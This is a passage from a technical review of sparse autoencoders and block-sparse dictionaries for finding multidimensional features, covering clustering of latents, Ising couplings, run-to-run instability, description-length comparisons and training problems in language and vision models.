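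For Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 latents to its two nearest neighbours and kept the links with a cosine of at least 0.5. They inspected about 2,000 of the resulting clusters by eye and found rings for weekdays and months, but nothing else that was clearly multi-dimensional. In the ring of months, "winter" falls between December and January. For GPT-2 Small, they divided about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters and found rings for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. An automatic score that favours clusters that do not split into simpler features ranked these three rings 9th, 15th and 28th.

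Mistral also uses the weekday plane that the clustering found. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's position in that plane and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. They measured the logit difference, Mistral's score for the old answer minus its score for the new one, so a lower value means a stronger effect. At layer 8, it averaged −2.01 for the clustered plane and −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the activations. When they reused both planes at layer 6, the clustered plane still worked (−2.32) but the fitted one did not (0.03). Dalili and Mahdavi did not run this kind of test in their block experiments.

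However, the method's results depend on the threshold. Twelve latents spaced evenly on a plain circle have a cosine of 0.87 with their neighbours. On a ring with three equal harmonics, the cosine is 0.46, so a threshold of 0.5 would put each latent in its own cluster. The method can also miss a captured manifold, because the latents that span its subspace may be orthogonal. Engels and colleagues do not know whether they found so few rings because the method is weak or because few exist.

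### Grouping by firing patterns

Bhalla and colleagues argue that latents should be grouped into manifolds by when they fire rather than by their decoder directions. They compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, the top three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Two measures separated the three manifolds most cleanly: the probability that one latent fires given that another does, and the couplings of an Ising model. Decoder cosine similarity and the correlation between activation values did not separate them. This test was easier than searching a whole dictionary, though, because the nine latents were chosen with knowledge of the manifolds.

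The Ising model comes from the physics of magnets. Let s_i be +1 if latent i fires and −1 if it does not. The model gives each pattern of firing the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

The fields h_i account for how often each latent fires. The coupling J_ij is zero exactly when latents i and j are independent given the states of all the others.

This last property lets the model discount indirect associations. Suppose a latent for sport is on for 10% of tokens. Two other latents each fire on 20% of tokens about sport and 1% of the rest, and are independent given whether the sport latent is on. They fire together almost five times as often as expected from their overall frequencies, but their coupling is zero because the sport latent explains the association. If the dictionary had no latent for sport, the coupling would be positive and the two might be grouped together.

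Couplings between latents are positive when the SAE captures a manifold and negative when it shatters one. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for communities of latents with strong couplings of either sign, then keep the communities whose codes have a few dominant principal components. On an SAE with 32,768 latents for Llama 3.1 8B, this recovered manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a manifold they had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. To display a group, they found it best to project the activations onto the span of its decoder directions. Decoding the group's latents alone, as Engels and colleagues did, showed the geometry less faithfully.

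Negative couplings are hard to estimate for rare latents. With 64 latents active per token, the average latent in this SAE fires on one token in 512, so two independent latents this common would fire together about once in 260,000 tokens. A latent for a single weekday might fire on one token in 10,000. Two independent latents that rare would fire together once in 100 million tokens, so a smaller sample could not show whether they exclude each other.

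Dilution causes more trouble, because a diluted group has couplings of both signs and does not form a clear community. Bhalla and colleagues place real SAEs in this regime. They say recovery after training is possible but unreliable, and they see it as a workaround until better dictionaries exist. Goodfire, where many of them work, is more optimistic and reports clear success, but doubts that this is the most efficient approach. The published examples show that the method can find manifolds, but not how often its groups are spurious. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried correlations and Ising-style couplings on their own SAEs for vision models, without much success.

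### The Manifold Zoo

Jerpelea and Ananthram then compared the two strategies on the Manifold Zoo, the synthetic data mentioned with the block-sparse featurizers, in which each sample sums four of 128 features. The SAE has as many parameters as the block dictionary and twelve active latents, to match the dictionary's four active blocks of three directions. Jerpelea and Ananthram say that these settings should be perfect for the blocks. Two methods group the SAE's latents after training. One is ValuePCA, and the other uses partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two latents after accounting for all the others.

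| Mean recovery R² | Features occur independently | Features tend to co-occur |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, ungrouped | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE latents, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE latents, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The score for ungrouped latents is surprisingly low given that half of the features are lines. If the SAE's latents cannot be negative, as is usual, a line centred on the origin needs one latent for each side, and the better of the two reconstructs only half of the variance. Some of the gain from grouping would then come from pairing these latents, not from reassembling curves.

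Grouping latents by how often they fire together can fail when separate features tend to appear together. Suppose a ring of weekdays and a ring of months are each covered by six latents, with two neighbouring latents active at any point. When one weekday latent fires, each of its two neighbours fires half the time and the other three never do, so the average is 0.2 across the other weekday latents. If months rarely appear with weekdays, month latents hardly ever fire at the same time, and the two rings are easy to tell apart. But if a month is present whenever a weekday is, each month latent fires a third of the time. The weekday latent then fires more often, on average, with month latents than with the other latents in its own ring.

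Partial correlation loses 0.06 when features co-occur, while ValuePCA loses 0.19, probably because partial correlation discounts associations that pass through other latents. Block training has a different safeguard against merging co-occurring features, since its loss depends on where activations lie and not only on which latents fire. Two rings span four dimensions, so a block of three directions can't reconstruct both, but it could reconstruct two lines. The safeguard therefore depends on the size of the features relative to the blocks.

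The irreducibility test of Engels and colleagues could detect some wrongly merged groups. If a group combines weekday and month, and the two vary independently, a rotation divides it into two independent planes, and the test would classify it as two features. The test could not help when the two features' positions are also linked, as with months and seasons.

### Latents that change from run to run

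If two SAEs trained on the same activations tile a ring in different places, as Bhalla and colleagues suggest, their individual latents will differ, but the plane containing the ring will stay the same.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested a version of this idea with 96 TopK SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if some latent there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10%, the unstable latents, reappeared in at most 5%. The main directions of one run's unstable latents described another run's unstable latents almost as well as that run's own main directions did, so the unstable latents occupied a similar subspace in each run.

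In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features in general position in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. The SAEs found the first 80 in nearly every run, but a latent from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the shared region is far larger than a plane. Its effective dimension is 59% to 65% of the activation dimension, or about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. It could contain hundreds of unrelated features, so this result does not link unstable latents to small manifolds. The unstable latents respond mostly to surface forms such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them harmed the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

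Instability is also a poor sign of tiling. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that an L1 penalty creates an incentive to add directions within a subspace, yet SAEs with this penalty had under 1% unstable latents, compared with 5% to 12% for TopK SAEs. Latents for weekdays may well be stable even when they tile the ring, since each can align with one of seven fixed points.

Choosing latents differently could make dictionaries more repeatable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. The new SAE reconstructed nearly as well as a normal one. But this procedure favours latents whose position stays fixed across runs, so it may discard those that share a subspace.

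Bhalla and colleagues found that the decoder directions of different kinds of SAEs matched poorly, but the SAEs' codes matched well on inputs from a single manifold. Some of this agreement is inevitable, since a code that reconstructs well has to preserve the geometry. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten block dictionaries on the Manifold Zoo from different seeds. Blocks from different runs corresponded almost one to one, except where features had split.

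### Reasons to group an existing SAE

Grouping latents after training can start from the many SAEs that researchers have already trained and labelled. It also leaves the reconstruction unchanged, whereas Dalili and Mahdavi's block dictionaries for GPT-2 reconstructed slightly worse than SAEs with the same number of active coefficients. Fixing a mistake in the grouping takes another clustering run, while fixing a wrong block size requires retraining the dictionary.

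Grouping latents after training doesn't require choosing a block size beforehand, and groups can vary in size. The clusters for Mistral 7B ranged from 2 latents to 1,000, although a cluster of 1,000 is more likely the result of a poor threshold than a feature. One-dimensional features can remain single latents. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to get the same flexibility by training blocks of one, two and three directions together, but the features did not end up in blocks of the right size.

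Grouping latents after training cannot recover features that the SAE failed to learn, including any rarer features crowded out by tiling, a risk that Michaud and colleagues raise. It also cannot cleanly separate two manifolds that share a latent.

### Missing comparisons on language models

The Manifold Zoo results come from synthetic data, and none of the studies discussed here repeats the comparison on a language model. Dalili and Mahdavi's member-prediction test on GPT-2 used labelled examples to choose which SAE latents to compare with the blocks. A group of latents found by Ising couplings might have come closer to the blocks' accuracy.

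A fair test would train a block dictionary and an SAE on the same activations, with the same number of directions and of active coefficients, then group the SAE's latents without labels and look for the same manifolds in both. The manifolds would come from the sentence templates that Bhalla and colleagues used for Llama. Recovery R² can't be computed because nobody knows a feature's true contribution to a real activation. The test could instead move an activation to another weekday's position, as Engels and colleagues did, once by editing inside the block and once by editing inside the group's subspace.

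The test should also use ordinary text, where weekdays, months, dates and times often appear together, because co-occurrence widened the blocks' lead in the Manifold Zoo. However, the Zoo's features have at most three dimensions, and a language model's features may have more dimensions than a block can hold.

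## Counting the cost of a multidimensional code

Matching two dictionaries on active coefficients is only one way to compare them at equal sparsity. Papers on SAEs usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of active latents per input. In a standard SAE, L0 counts both the units the encoder activates and the coefficients the decoder receives. In a block dictionary, these two counts differ. The SASA that Dalili and Mahdavi trained on GPT-2 activates 20 blocks of size 6 per token, so its L0 is 20 if we count blocks and 120 if we count coefficients.

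### Units or numbers

| Design | Active units | Active numbers | Bits to say which units are on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 24,576 latents | 120 | 120 | 1,089 |
| SASA, 4,096 blocks of size 6 | 20 | 120 | 179 |
| Mixture, 32,000 regions with ten directions | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| Raw GPT-2 activation | – | 768 | 0 |

Counting active units makes codes with large blocks look sparser than they are. At an L0 of 20, blocks of size 6 can use 120 numbers, while an SAE can use only 20. A single block with 768 directions copies every GPT-2 activation exactly with an L0 of 1. The mixture of factor analyzers also looks sparser than it is, because counting one active region assumes that only the most probable region matters. A mixture's responsibilities are rarely exactly zero, and Fel and colleagues find that sending all of them takes many bits. Keeping only the largest removes most of those bits and barely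 changes the explained variance.

Counting the numbers in each code favours the SAE, which can place its 120 numbers on any latents. A block that represents a plain ring needs only two coordinates, but the count includes all six.

Reconstruction error cannot determine the best block size, because it favors the largest blocks under one convention and the smallest under another. If G and k are fixed, adding a direction to every block cannot raise the lowest achievable error, because the new coordinates can stay at zero. On DINOv3, explained variance improved with every increase in b. If the number of directions and the number of active numbers are fixed instead, an SAE with signed latents can always do at least as well as a block code, because any code with 20 active blocks of size 6 is also a code with 120 active latents. On GPT-2, the CE score fell as the blocks grew.

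### Description length

A neutral criterion would measure units and numbers on the same scale. Description length measures both in bits. To send an activation to someone who already has the decoder, the sender transmits which units are on and their values, and the receiver rebuilds the activation to an agreed accuracy. Under the minimum description length principle, the preferred model is the one that needs the fewest bits.

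An early application to SAEs came from Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*. They bound the cost of a code with L0 active latents out of N by

L0 · (B + log₂ N)

where B is the number of bits per value. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 of 25,000 latents active and B = 7, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, although the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, so the two messages are not equally accurate.

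Too much sparsity also increases the number of bits needed. Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, which has an L0 of 1, and calculate that it needs 13,993 bits. They get that figure by multiplying 7 by log₂ N (1,999). Their formula adds the two, which gives 2,006 bits, still more than 1,405.

Description length and L0 can disagree about feature splitting. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs, independently. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version has the lower L0 (0.19 against 0.20), but specifying which latents are on takes 0.954 bits per input, against 0.938 for the two-latent version. If A and B instead occur together on 8% of inputs, the three latents need only 0.685 bits, so splitting gives the shorter description.

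They tested the criterion on handwritten digits, using SAEs with different widths and sparsities but the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that look like pen strokes. Denser SAEs had latents for small fragments, and sparser ones had latents resembling whole digits from the dataset. Strokes are a sensible way to describe digits, but these descriptions of the latents are based on looking at a sample of them.

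### The four costs of a block code

Fel and colleagues extend the calculation to blocks. The cost of an activation is

L(x) = log₂ C(G, k) + L(z) + L(r) + L(D)/N

where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k of G blocks, r = x − x̂ is the residual, and N is now the number of activations that share the dictionary.

Specifying which 120 of the SAE's 24,576 latents are active takes log₂ C(24,576, 120), or 1,089 bits. Specifying which 20 of 4,096 blocks are active takes 179 bits. Both codes then send 120 coordinates, so the 910-bit difference comes entirely from the selection.

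Encoding a coordinate with variance σ² takes ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits, where δ is the tolerated squared error per coordinate. For example, a coordinate with variance 16δ takes 2 bits. If σ² is below δ, the coordinate takes no bits. The formula weights the number of bits for each block by how often the block fires.

**Residual.** The same formula applies to the 768 principal directions of whatever the dictionary leaves unexplained. A larger block lengthens the code for the coordinates but usually shortens the code for the residual, and this trade-off can produce a best block size.

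**Dictionary.** Specifying a b-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes b(d − b) numbers, because the choice of axes inside the block doesn't matter. With 8,192 blocks of size 3 and d = 768, that makes 18.8 million numbers. The formula uses ½ log₂ N bits for each, which comes to 2.5 bits per activation over 100 million activations. Over one million activations it comes to 187 bits per activation, more than selecting blocks takes in the GPT-2 example.

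Selecting an active unit takes about 9 bits in both dictionaries. Those bits select all six coordinates of a block, whereas an SAE needs a new index for each one. The block code uses fewer bits on selection because it can't choose coordinates individually, and this is worthwhile only if the feature uses the coordinates. The table assumes 7 bits for an SAE value and 8 for a block coordinate, which also needs a sign.

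| Dimensions of the feature | SAE, one latent per dimension | Block of 6, sending every coordinate | Block of 6, if idle coordinates are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 bits | 57 bits | 17 bits |
| 2 | 32 bits | 57 bits | 25 bits |
| 4 | 64 bits | 57 bits | 41 bits |
| 6 | 96 bits | 57 bits | 57 bits |

An activation made of 120 unrelated one-dimensional features, each in its own block, would need 120 blocks and 720 coordinates, because the block dictionary can't switch on one direction in a block without the rest.

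The 1,089-bit figure also depends on treating every set of 120 latents as equally likely. If an SAE's latents tend to fire in groups, a sender who knows the groups can use a shorter code. If they always fire in fixed groups of six, selecting them takes 179 bits, the same as for blocks. Part of the gap therefore depends on how the SAE's latents are encoded, and grouping them after training could close some of it.

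### Block size on DINOv3

The formula requires a value for δ. Fel and colleagues chose it by testing how much they could distort DINOv3's activations before they stopped being useful. They rounded every coordinate to a multiple of a step size, tried 13 step sizes, and passed the results to linear probes trained on the original activations. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped until the explained variance fell to about 80%. Depth estimation needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy. They therefore focus on distortions of 20% and 10% of the variance, and also report 5% and 1%.

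Rounding is an imperfect stand-in for a dictionary's errors. It spreads small errors over all coordinates, whereas a dictionary is more likely to drop weak or rare features entirely. A dictionary that explains 80% of the variance might therefore hurt task performance more than rounding that explains the same amount.

Fel and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of each variant, with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, 8 to 64 of them active, and block sizes from 1 to 32. At 20% distortion, the Grassmannian variant gave the shortest description at block sizes of 2 to 4, and its best size shrank as the dictionary widened. The Vanilla variant, which has a free encoder and decoder, did best at sizes 1 to 3. Group Lasso tolerated the largest blocks but left a residual that took more bits to describe. The researchers state that blocks beat single directions for all variants, which fits poorly with a best size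 of 1 in some Vanilla settings. They also warn that the minima in description length are shallow, and they trust the direction of the effect more than any particular size.

Their conclusion again follows the unit-counting convention, comparing block sizes at the same G and k. The single-direction dictionary in each comparison has fewer directions and fewer active numbers than the block dictionaries, although the residual term increases with the variance it misses. A matched comparison would pair 16 active blocks out of 8,192 (b = 4) with 64 active latents out of 32,768, both of which are in the sweep. Selecting the blocks takes 164 bits and selecting the latents takes 664, but the latents should leave a smaller residual.

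The Grassmannian result also has a weak baseline. With b = 1, that variant is an SAE whose encoder is tied to its decoder, and a free encoder can correct for some interference between features. The Vanilla result compares blocks with an ordinary SAE more fairly, and the advantage of blocks is smaller there.

Fel and colleagues attribute Vanilla's smaller blocks to its untied dictionary, which can already spread structure over several directions. The formula may also contribute, because it uses the variance of the raw codes, while Vanilla limits the Frobenius norm of a whole block to 1. In a block with four directions of equal length, each has length at most ½, so its codes must be at least twice as large as those of a single direction of length 1 to make the same contribution. This adds at least one bit per coordinate.

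### How many dimensions a block uses

The best block size for a dictionary can differ from the number of dimensions each block uses. Fel and colleagues measure how many dimensions a block uses by its stable rank, the total variance of its codes divided by the variance along their strongest direction. The stable rank equals 1 if the codes lie on a line and b if they spread evenly over all b directions.

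On DINOv3, the mean stable rank levels off between 2 and 4, even when blocks have 16 dimensions. In their blog post, Fel and colleagues average over 32,000 concepts and conclude that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions. They suggest that this reflects the three-dimensional scenes that images depict.

Another reported measure, the effective rank, gives different results. It is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares and is more sensitive to weak directions. For blocks of size 16, the effective rank is about ten in the Vanilla and Grassmannian variants (60% to 66% of the allotted dimensions) and just under three in Group Lasso (17%).

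A block can have both a low stable rank and a high effective rank. If one direction has variance 1 and the other fifteen have 0.15 each, the stable rank is 3.25 and the effective rank is 12. The weaker directions may be noise, interference from other features, or a real part of the concept. In the InceptionV1 curve block, they are part of the concept. Its three largest harmonics span six dimensions, but their stable rank is only 3.4 if each harmonic divides its variance equally between its two directions.

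A block's rank is also a poor measure of a feature's dimensionality when blocks and features don't correspond. In synthetic data, Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three one-dimensional features sharing a block, which would give a stable rank of up to 3 without any multidimensional feature. On DINOv3 and CLIP, where they settled on blocks of size 3 after trying many configurations, most features were split among several blocks, so the rank of one block understates such a feature's dimensionality.

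### Sensitivity to precision, distortion and width

If two codes send the same number of coordinates, the precision of those coordinates cancels out of the comparison, apart from the sign bit. Otherwise it matters a great deal. Ayonrinde and colleagues lower the precision until the reconstruction error exceeds the tolerance, which gave about 5 bits per active value on the digits. Fel and colleagues don't have to choose a precision, because they use the theoretical code length of a Gaussian variable. But the points on a ring aren't Gaussian. For a ring of radius 1 and δ = 0.01, their formula gives 5.6 bits, whereas sending an angle to the same accuracy takes about 3.7. Their criterion therefore gives a dictionary a better score for finding the plane of a ring, but not for also finding the ring.

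Tightening the distortion from 20% to 1% adds 2.2 bits for every coordinate and residual direction whose variance is above both thresholds. The number of bits needed for selection stays the same. With 768 residual directions, the residual could need up to 1,660 more bits, so at 1% it may well account for most of the total. The ranking would then mostly reflect reconstruction.

Fel and colleagues replace ½ log₂(σ²/δ) with ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) so that the number of bits doesn't change abruptly at the threshold. A direction whose variance equals δ then takes half a bit instead of none. If a dictionary explains 80% of the variance and spreads its residual evenly, this adds 384 bits at the 20% level, even though the errors are within the tolerance and were meant to need no bits. At fixed G and k, this probably also favours larger blocks, because they leave smaller residuals.

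Doubling the number of blocks adds about one bit per active block to the code for which blocks are active, so widening the dictionary adds few bits per example when the dataset is large. A wide dictionary can cover one feature with several small blocks, which may be why the best block size falls. The sweep also excluded dictionaries with more than 160,000 directions, so with 32,768 blocks it tested only block sizes 1 to 4 and could not have found a larger optimum.

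### Bits on a language model

Published description-length and stable-rank measurements of block dictionaries seem to cover only vision models, but the GPT-2 comparison allows a rough estimate. SASA and the SAE both have 24,576 directions and 120 active numbers. Assuming the same precisions as before, SASA needs 1,139 bits for its selection and coordinates, and the SAE needs 1,929. SASA reconstructs less accurately, but the number of bits needed to encode the residual can't be calculated from a CE score.

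A better comparison is therefore between codes with similar CE scores, such as the TopK SAE with 30 active latents and the SASA with 20 active blocks that nearly matched it.

| | SAE, 30 of 12,288 latents | SASA, 20 of 2,048 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 300 bits | 159 bits |
| Coordinates | 210 bits | 960 bits |
| Total | 510 bits | 1,119 bits |

Here the SAE needs less than half as many bits as the blocks. Even without the sign bit, blocks would need fewer bits only if a coordinate took less than about 1.6 bits. That is possible if most of a block's coordinates vary little, but we can't tell from these figures whether they do. Still, the estimate suggests that the DINOv3 result may not carry over to GPT-2.

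One result does favour subspaces on GPT-2, although the baseline is PCA rather than an SAE. Dalili and Mahdavi divided layer 7 activations into 256 clusters, fitted 16 principal directions in each, and reconstructed held-out activations from up to 16 of these local subspaces. This explained 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for the first 256 principal components of the whole dataset. Both methods use up to 256 dimensions, and specifying which 16 of the 256 subspaces are used takes only 83 bits.

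### Fewer bits and better explanations

A short code can be as unreadable as a compressed file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call independent additivity: a person must be able to understand each feature separately, and the explanation of several features together must be the sum of their explanations. Dictionaries with linear decoders meet this requirement, and so do blocks if we treat each whole block as one feature. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention group-sparse autoencoders as a particularly interesting case. The requirement excludes decoders in which latents interact, even if they need few bits.

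Even with this requirement, the shortest code may have a known defect, absorption. In an example they give, every bird is an animal. Suppose "animal" applies to 10% of inputs and "bird" to 2%. A dictionary with absorption has latents for "bird" and "animal but not bird", and specifying which are active takes 0.544 bits per input. Separate latents for "animal" and "bird" take 0.610 bits if the sender encodes them independently, so minimizing description length favours absorption, as minimizing L0 does. Sending "bird" only when "animal" is on reduces this to 0.541 bits. The better dictionary then has the shorter code by half a percent, but only because the coding scheme already contains the hierarchy.

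The GPT-2 results are also mixed. SASA used far fewer bits for selection and showed less absorption, but its automatic explanations were less accurate. Description length measures the bits in a code, not how long a description a person needs for each unit. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, an explanation should end in a natural-language statement, which their calculation leaves out.

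*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) separates these ideas by calling sparsity "parsimony" and description length "conciseness". It credits the switch to conciseness with solving three problems of SAEs: unwanted feature splitting, the choice of width and the lack of a unique explanation. That is more credit than the evidence in *Interpretability as Compression* supports, since it consists of toy calculations and handwritten digits. *Evaluating Explanations* also leaves open how to make such explanations pick out features that matter causally. Description length can't be used to answer this, because it is calculated only from the activations, not from what later layers do with them.

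No one has turned the criterion into a reliable training method. Ayonrinde and colleagues use it to choose among trained SAEs and leave adding it to the loss for future work. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried a simple version when training blocks of mixed sizes. They subtracted a penalty proportional to block size from each block's length before ranking the blocks. This did not sort the features correctly either, although a correct assignment would have had a lower loss than blocks of equal size.

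## Training difficulties and scale

Mixed block sizes can disrupt training, but in Jerpelea and Ananthram's tests on the Manifold Zoo, training also went wrong when all blocks had the same size.

### Block splitting

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained block dictionaries from ten different seeds and counted how many blocks each feature needed to reach a recovery R² above 0.8. Features needed one block, two blocks, or more than eight, which they counted as a failure. A single block nearly always recovered lines, spheres, helices and tori, but it recovered other shapes, such as circles and flat disks, only in some runs. Every feature was recovered by a single block in at least one of the ten runs, so one block can represent each of these shapes.

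The splitting persisted in dictionaries of 512, 256 and 128 blocks. The smallest has exactly one block per feature, so a surplus of blocks does not explain the splitting. Allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every feature split, presumably because the spare slots let a second block fire without penalty. Neither removing the auxiliary loss nor dropping the schedule that changes k during training made a significant difference.

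To see how splits form, Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks through training. Around the third pass over the data, both blocks in a pair begin to respond to the same feature, and their subspaces overlap about twice as much as random ones. The subspaces then move apart until they are nearly orthogonal, each covering some of the feature's dimensions. Jerpelea and Ananthram guess that both blocks first pick up the feature's strongest axes. Each block gets a gradient only from the inputs on which it fires, which reinforces whatever distinguishes it from the other. After the separation, each block supplies something the other lacks, so removing either one raises the loss.

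They say they do not fully understand this. The two blocks would reconstruct the feature best by firing together, but that takes two of the four slots, and they fire together only somewhat more often than chance. Unlike tiling latents, which cover different stretches of a curve, these blocks cover different axes of the same stretch.

The nuclear-norm penalty in SASA would probably not prevent such a split. Suppose a feature spans three dimensions and the dictionary reconstructs it exactly. One block with all three dimensions has a nuclear norm of 3. If one block has two of the dimensions and another has the third, their norms are 2 and 1, so the total penalty is the same. The penalty discourages a second block only when both blocks cover the same dimensions, as with the two blocks that shared a circle by quarters.

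### Tournament Top-K

Jerpelea and Ananthram's remedy changes how the encoder selects blocks. For each input, Tournament Top-K works as follows:

1. Go through the blocks in order of code length, longest first.
2. Compare each block with the blocks accepted so far. If its overlap with one of them is above 0.1, skip it and record a win for the accepted block.
3. Otherwise, accept it.
4. Stop after accepting k blocks.

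Suppose k is 2, blocks A, B and C have code lengths 5, 4 and 3, and A overlaps with B. Plain TopK keeps A and B, while the tournament keeps A and C. Once the overlap between two blocks passes 0.5, the one with more wins beats the other in every later contest. The overlap measure counts only the directions that the blocks use. The contests begin after about 16 passes over the data.

The rule needs two thresholds because many pairs of blocks overlap early in training and later settle on different features. At that stage, they look the same as pairs that are splitting a feature. According to Jerpelea and Ananthram, the 0.1 threshold is right only about a third of the time, so decisions made at that threshold are reversible. If two blocks do share a feature, the rule stops them from firing together, and whichever one fires has to reconstruct the whole feature alone. Both blocks therefore grow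 towards the full subspace and their overlap passes 0.5, whereas pairs with separate features have no such pressure to overlap.

On the dataset where features tend to occur together, the fraction of well-recovered manifolds rose from 0.77 to 0.90, and the mean recovery R² rose too. (They also report 0.77 as the mean recovery R² of ordinary blocks on this dataset, so the two figures may be the same measure under different names.)

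This result is promising, but it comes from one synthetic dataset whose features lie in randomly placed subspaces. In a language model, two separate features, such as a general one and a more specific one, might overlap and occur on the same input. The tournament would allow only one of their blocks to fire on any input, which would be a new form of absorption.

### Blocks of different sizes

The mixed-size dictionary contained 128 blocks of one direction, 38 of two and 90 of three. Jerpelea and Ananthram hoped that the small blocks would represent lines and the large ones curved features, but all four selection rules they tried failed.

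Selecting blocks by the length of their codes favoured large blocks, whose codes are longer on average. Most lines ended up in blocks of three directions, and the curved features collapsed. Dividing each length by √b, where b is the number of directions in the block, produced the opposite bias. Yuan and Lin use this weight for groups of different sizes. For example, if the points on a sphere have length 1, the block that holds the whole sphere scores 1/√3, or 0.58, on every point. The coordinate along one of the sphere's axes is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so a single direction along that axis scores higher than the whole block on 42% of the points. The weight corrects for the length of noise, which grows with the number of dimensions, but the length of a feature need not grow with the number of dimensions it spans.

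The other two rules were the deduction proportional to block size, covered with the description-length results, and learned thresholds with a penalty on the number of active blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram blame early training. Once a feature has settled in a block of the wrong size, moving it would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it, so gradient descent leaves it there. They suggest that something like the tournament might be needed.

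### Unrelated features in one block

When all blocks have three directions, up to three lines can end up sharing one. A related problem affects crosscoders, which are dictionaries that researchers train jointly on two networks to find out which features the networks share. In the block version, the two activations x_A and x_B of the same input produce one code:

a_g = E_g^A x_A + E_g^B x_B

The encoder keeps the k longest codes. Each network has its own decoder directions, D_g^A and D_g^B, which turn the shared code into that network's reconstruction.

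Jerpelea and Ananthram tested this on a version of the Manifold Zoo with 64 shared features, 32 that exist only in network A and 32 only in network B. The crosscoder often put an A-only feature and a B-only feature in the same block. In a standard crosscoder, both decoders multiply the same number, so two features could share a latent only if they always had the same strength. In a block of size 3, a ring from A can use two coordinates while a line from B independently uses the third. When both features are present, they activate one block instead of two. A researcher comparing the networks would wrongly conclude that the block represents a shared feature.

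The fix is to divide the blocks into shared, A-only and B-only pools before training. The decoder for A is set to zero on the B-only blocks, and vice versa. This made collisions much rarer in the synthetic test. On DINOv3 and CLIP, Jerpelea and Ananthram used 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 exclusive to each model. The crosscoder recovered 82% of the blocks in a separate dictionary for DINOv3 but only 53% of those for CLIP, and 62% of the CLIP blocks it recovered were in the shared pool. They don't know whether CLIP's features are mostly a subset of DINOv3's or just harder to recover. The pool sizes, which the researcher chooses, may also influence the answer.

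### Dead and always-active blocks

There is little evidence on how often blocks end up dead. In the crosscoder for DINOv3 and CLIP, only one of 8,192 blocks was dead. In contrast, *bsf_070926* (asher577, 2026), an unreviewed model card that one person posted on Hugging Face, reports that only 362 of 4,096 blocks are alive in a Vanilla featurizer for the language model Qwen3-8B. The blocks have size 64, and 16 are active per token.

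According to the card, about eight blocks are always on and carry roughly half the energy. Together they have 512 coordinates, an eighth of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, so this part of the code resembles PCA more than a sparse dictionary. The median live block fires on 1.16% of tokens. The training settings were unusual. The blocks were far larger than those in published work, and the card describes the loss as "pure MSE", which suggests there was no auxiliary loss to revive dead blocks.

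The evidence is firmer for standard SAEs. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares TopK SAEs trained in the same way on language, vision, protein and genomic models. The share of dead latents ranged from under 5% to over 95%. Every language model had a setting with no dead latents, while many vision and protein models had mostly dead latents even at their best setting. If blocks behave like latents, the Qwen3-8B result reflects one training run more than language models in general.

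SASA uses an auxiliary loss that trains dead coordinates to reconstruct the remaining error. On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi treat a coordinate as dead if it has not fired for 100 training steps, or about 410,000 tokens, and train up to 384 dead coordinates at a time.

### Massive activations and selection by length

In all the layers with many dead latents, a few dimensions take large, almost constant values on every token. These outliers could also distort block selection, since the encoder ranks blocks by the length of their codes.

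Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction accounts for up to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of several language models. Standard TopK SAEs reconstruct this direction with dozens of latents whose other components cancel out, and each training run finds a different set of latents. On average, 47 of the 50 latents that matter most to GPT-2's predictions had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

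In 768 dimensions, a random three-dimensional subspace typically has a cosine of √(3/768), or about 0.06, with any given direction. If an activation has a component of length 100 along the massive direction, a tied block unrelated to that direction gets a code of length roughly 6, which would outrank a block that correctly detects a feature of length 1. Training can counteract this by turning blocks away from the massive direction or giving that direction its own block, and a free encoder can learn to ignore it. Delisle and Tan tested only SAEs with single directions, so it is unknown how much of the distortion remains in blocks after training.

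Blocks in the Vanilla and Grassmannian variants are also free to tile, because these variants do not penalise the size of a code. Adding a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2 raised the share of its top 50 latents that reappear in other runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, and changed sparsity and error by less than 1%. The Group Lasso variant's penalty might have the same effect.

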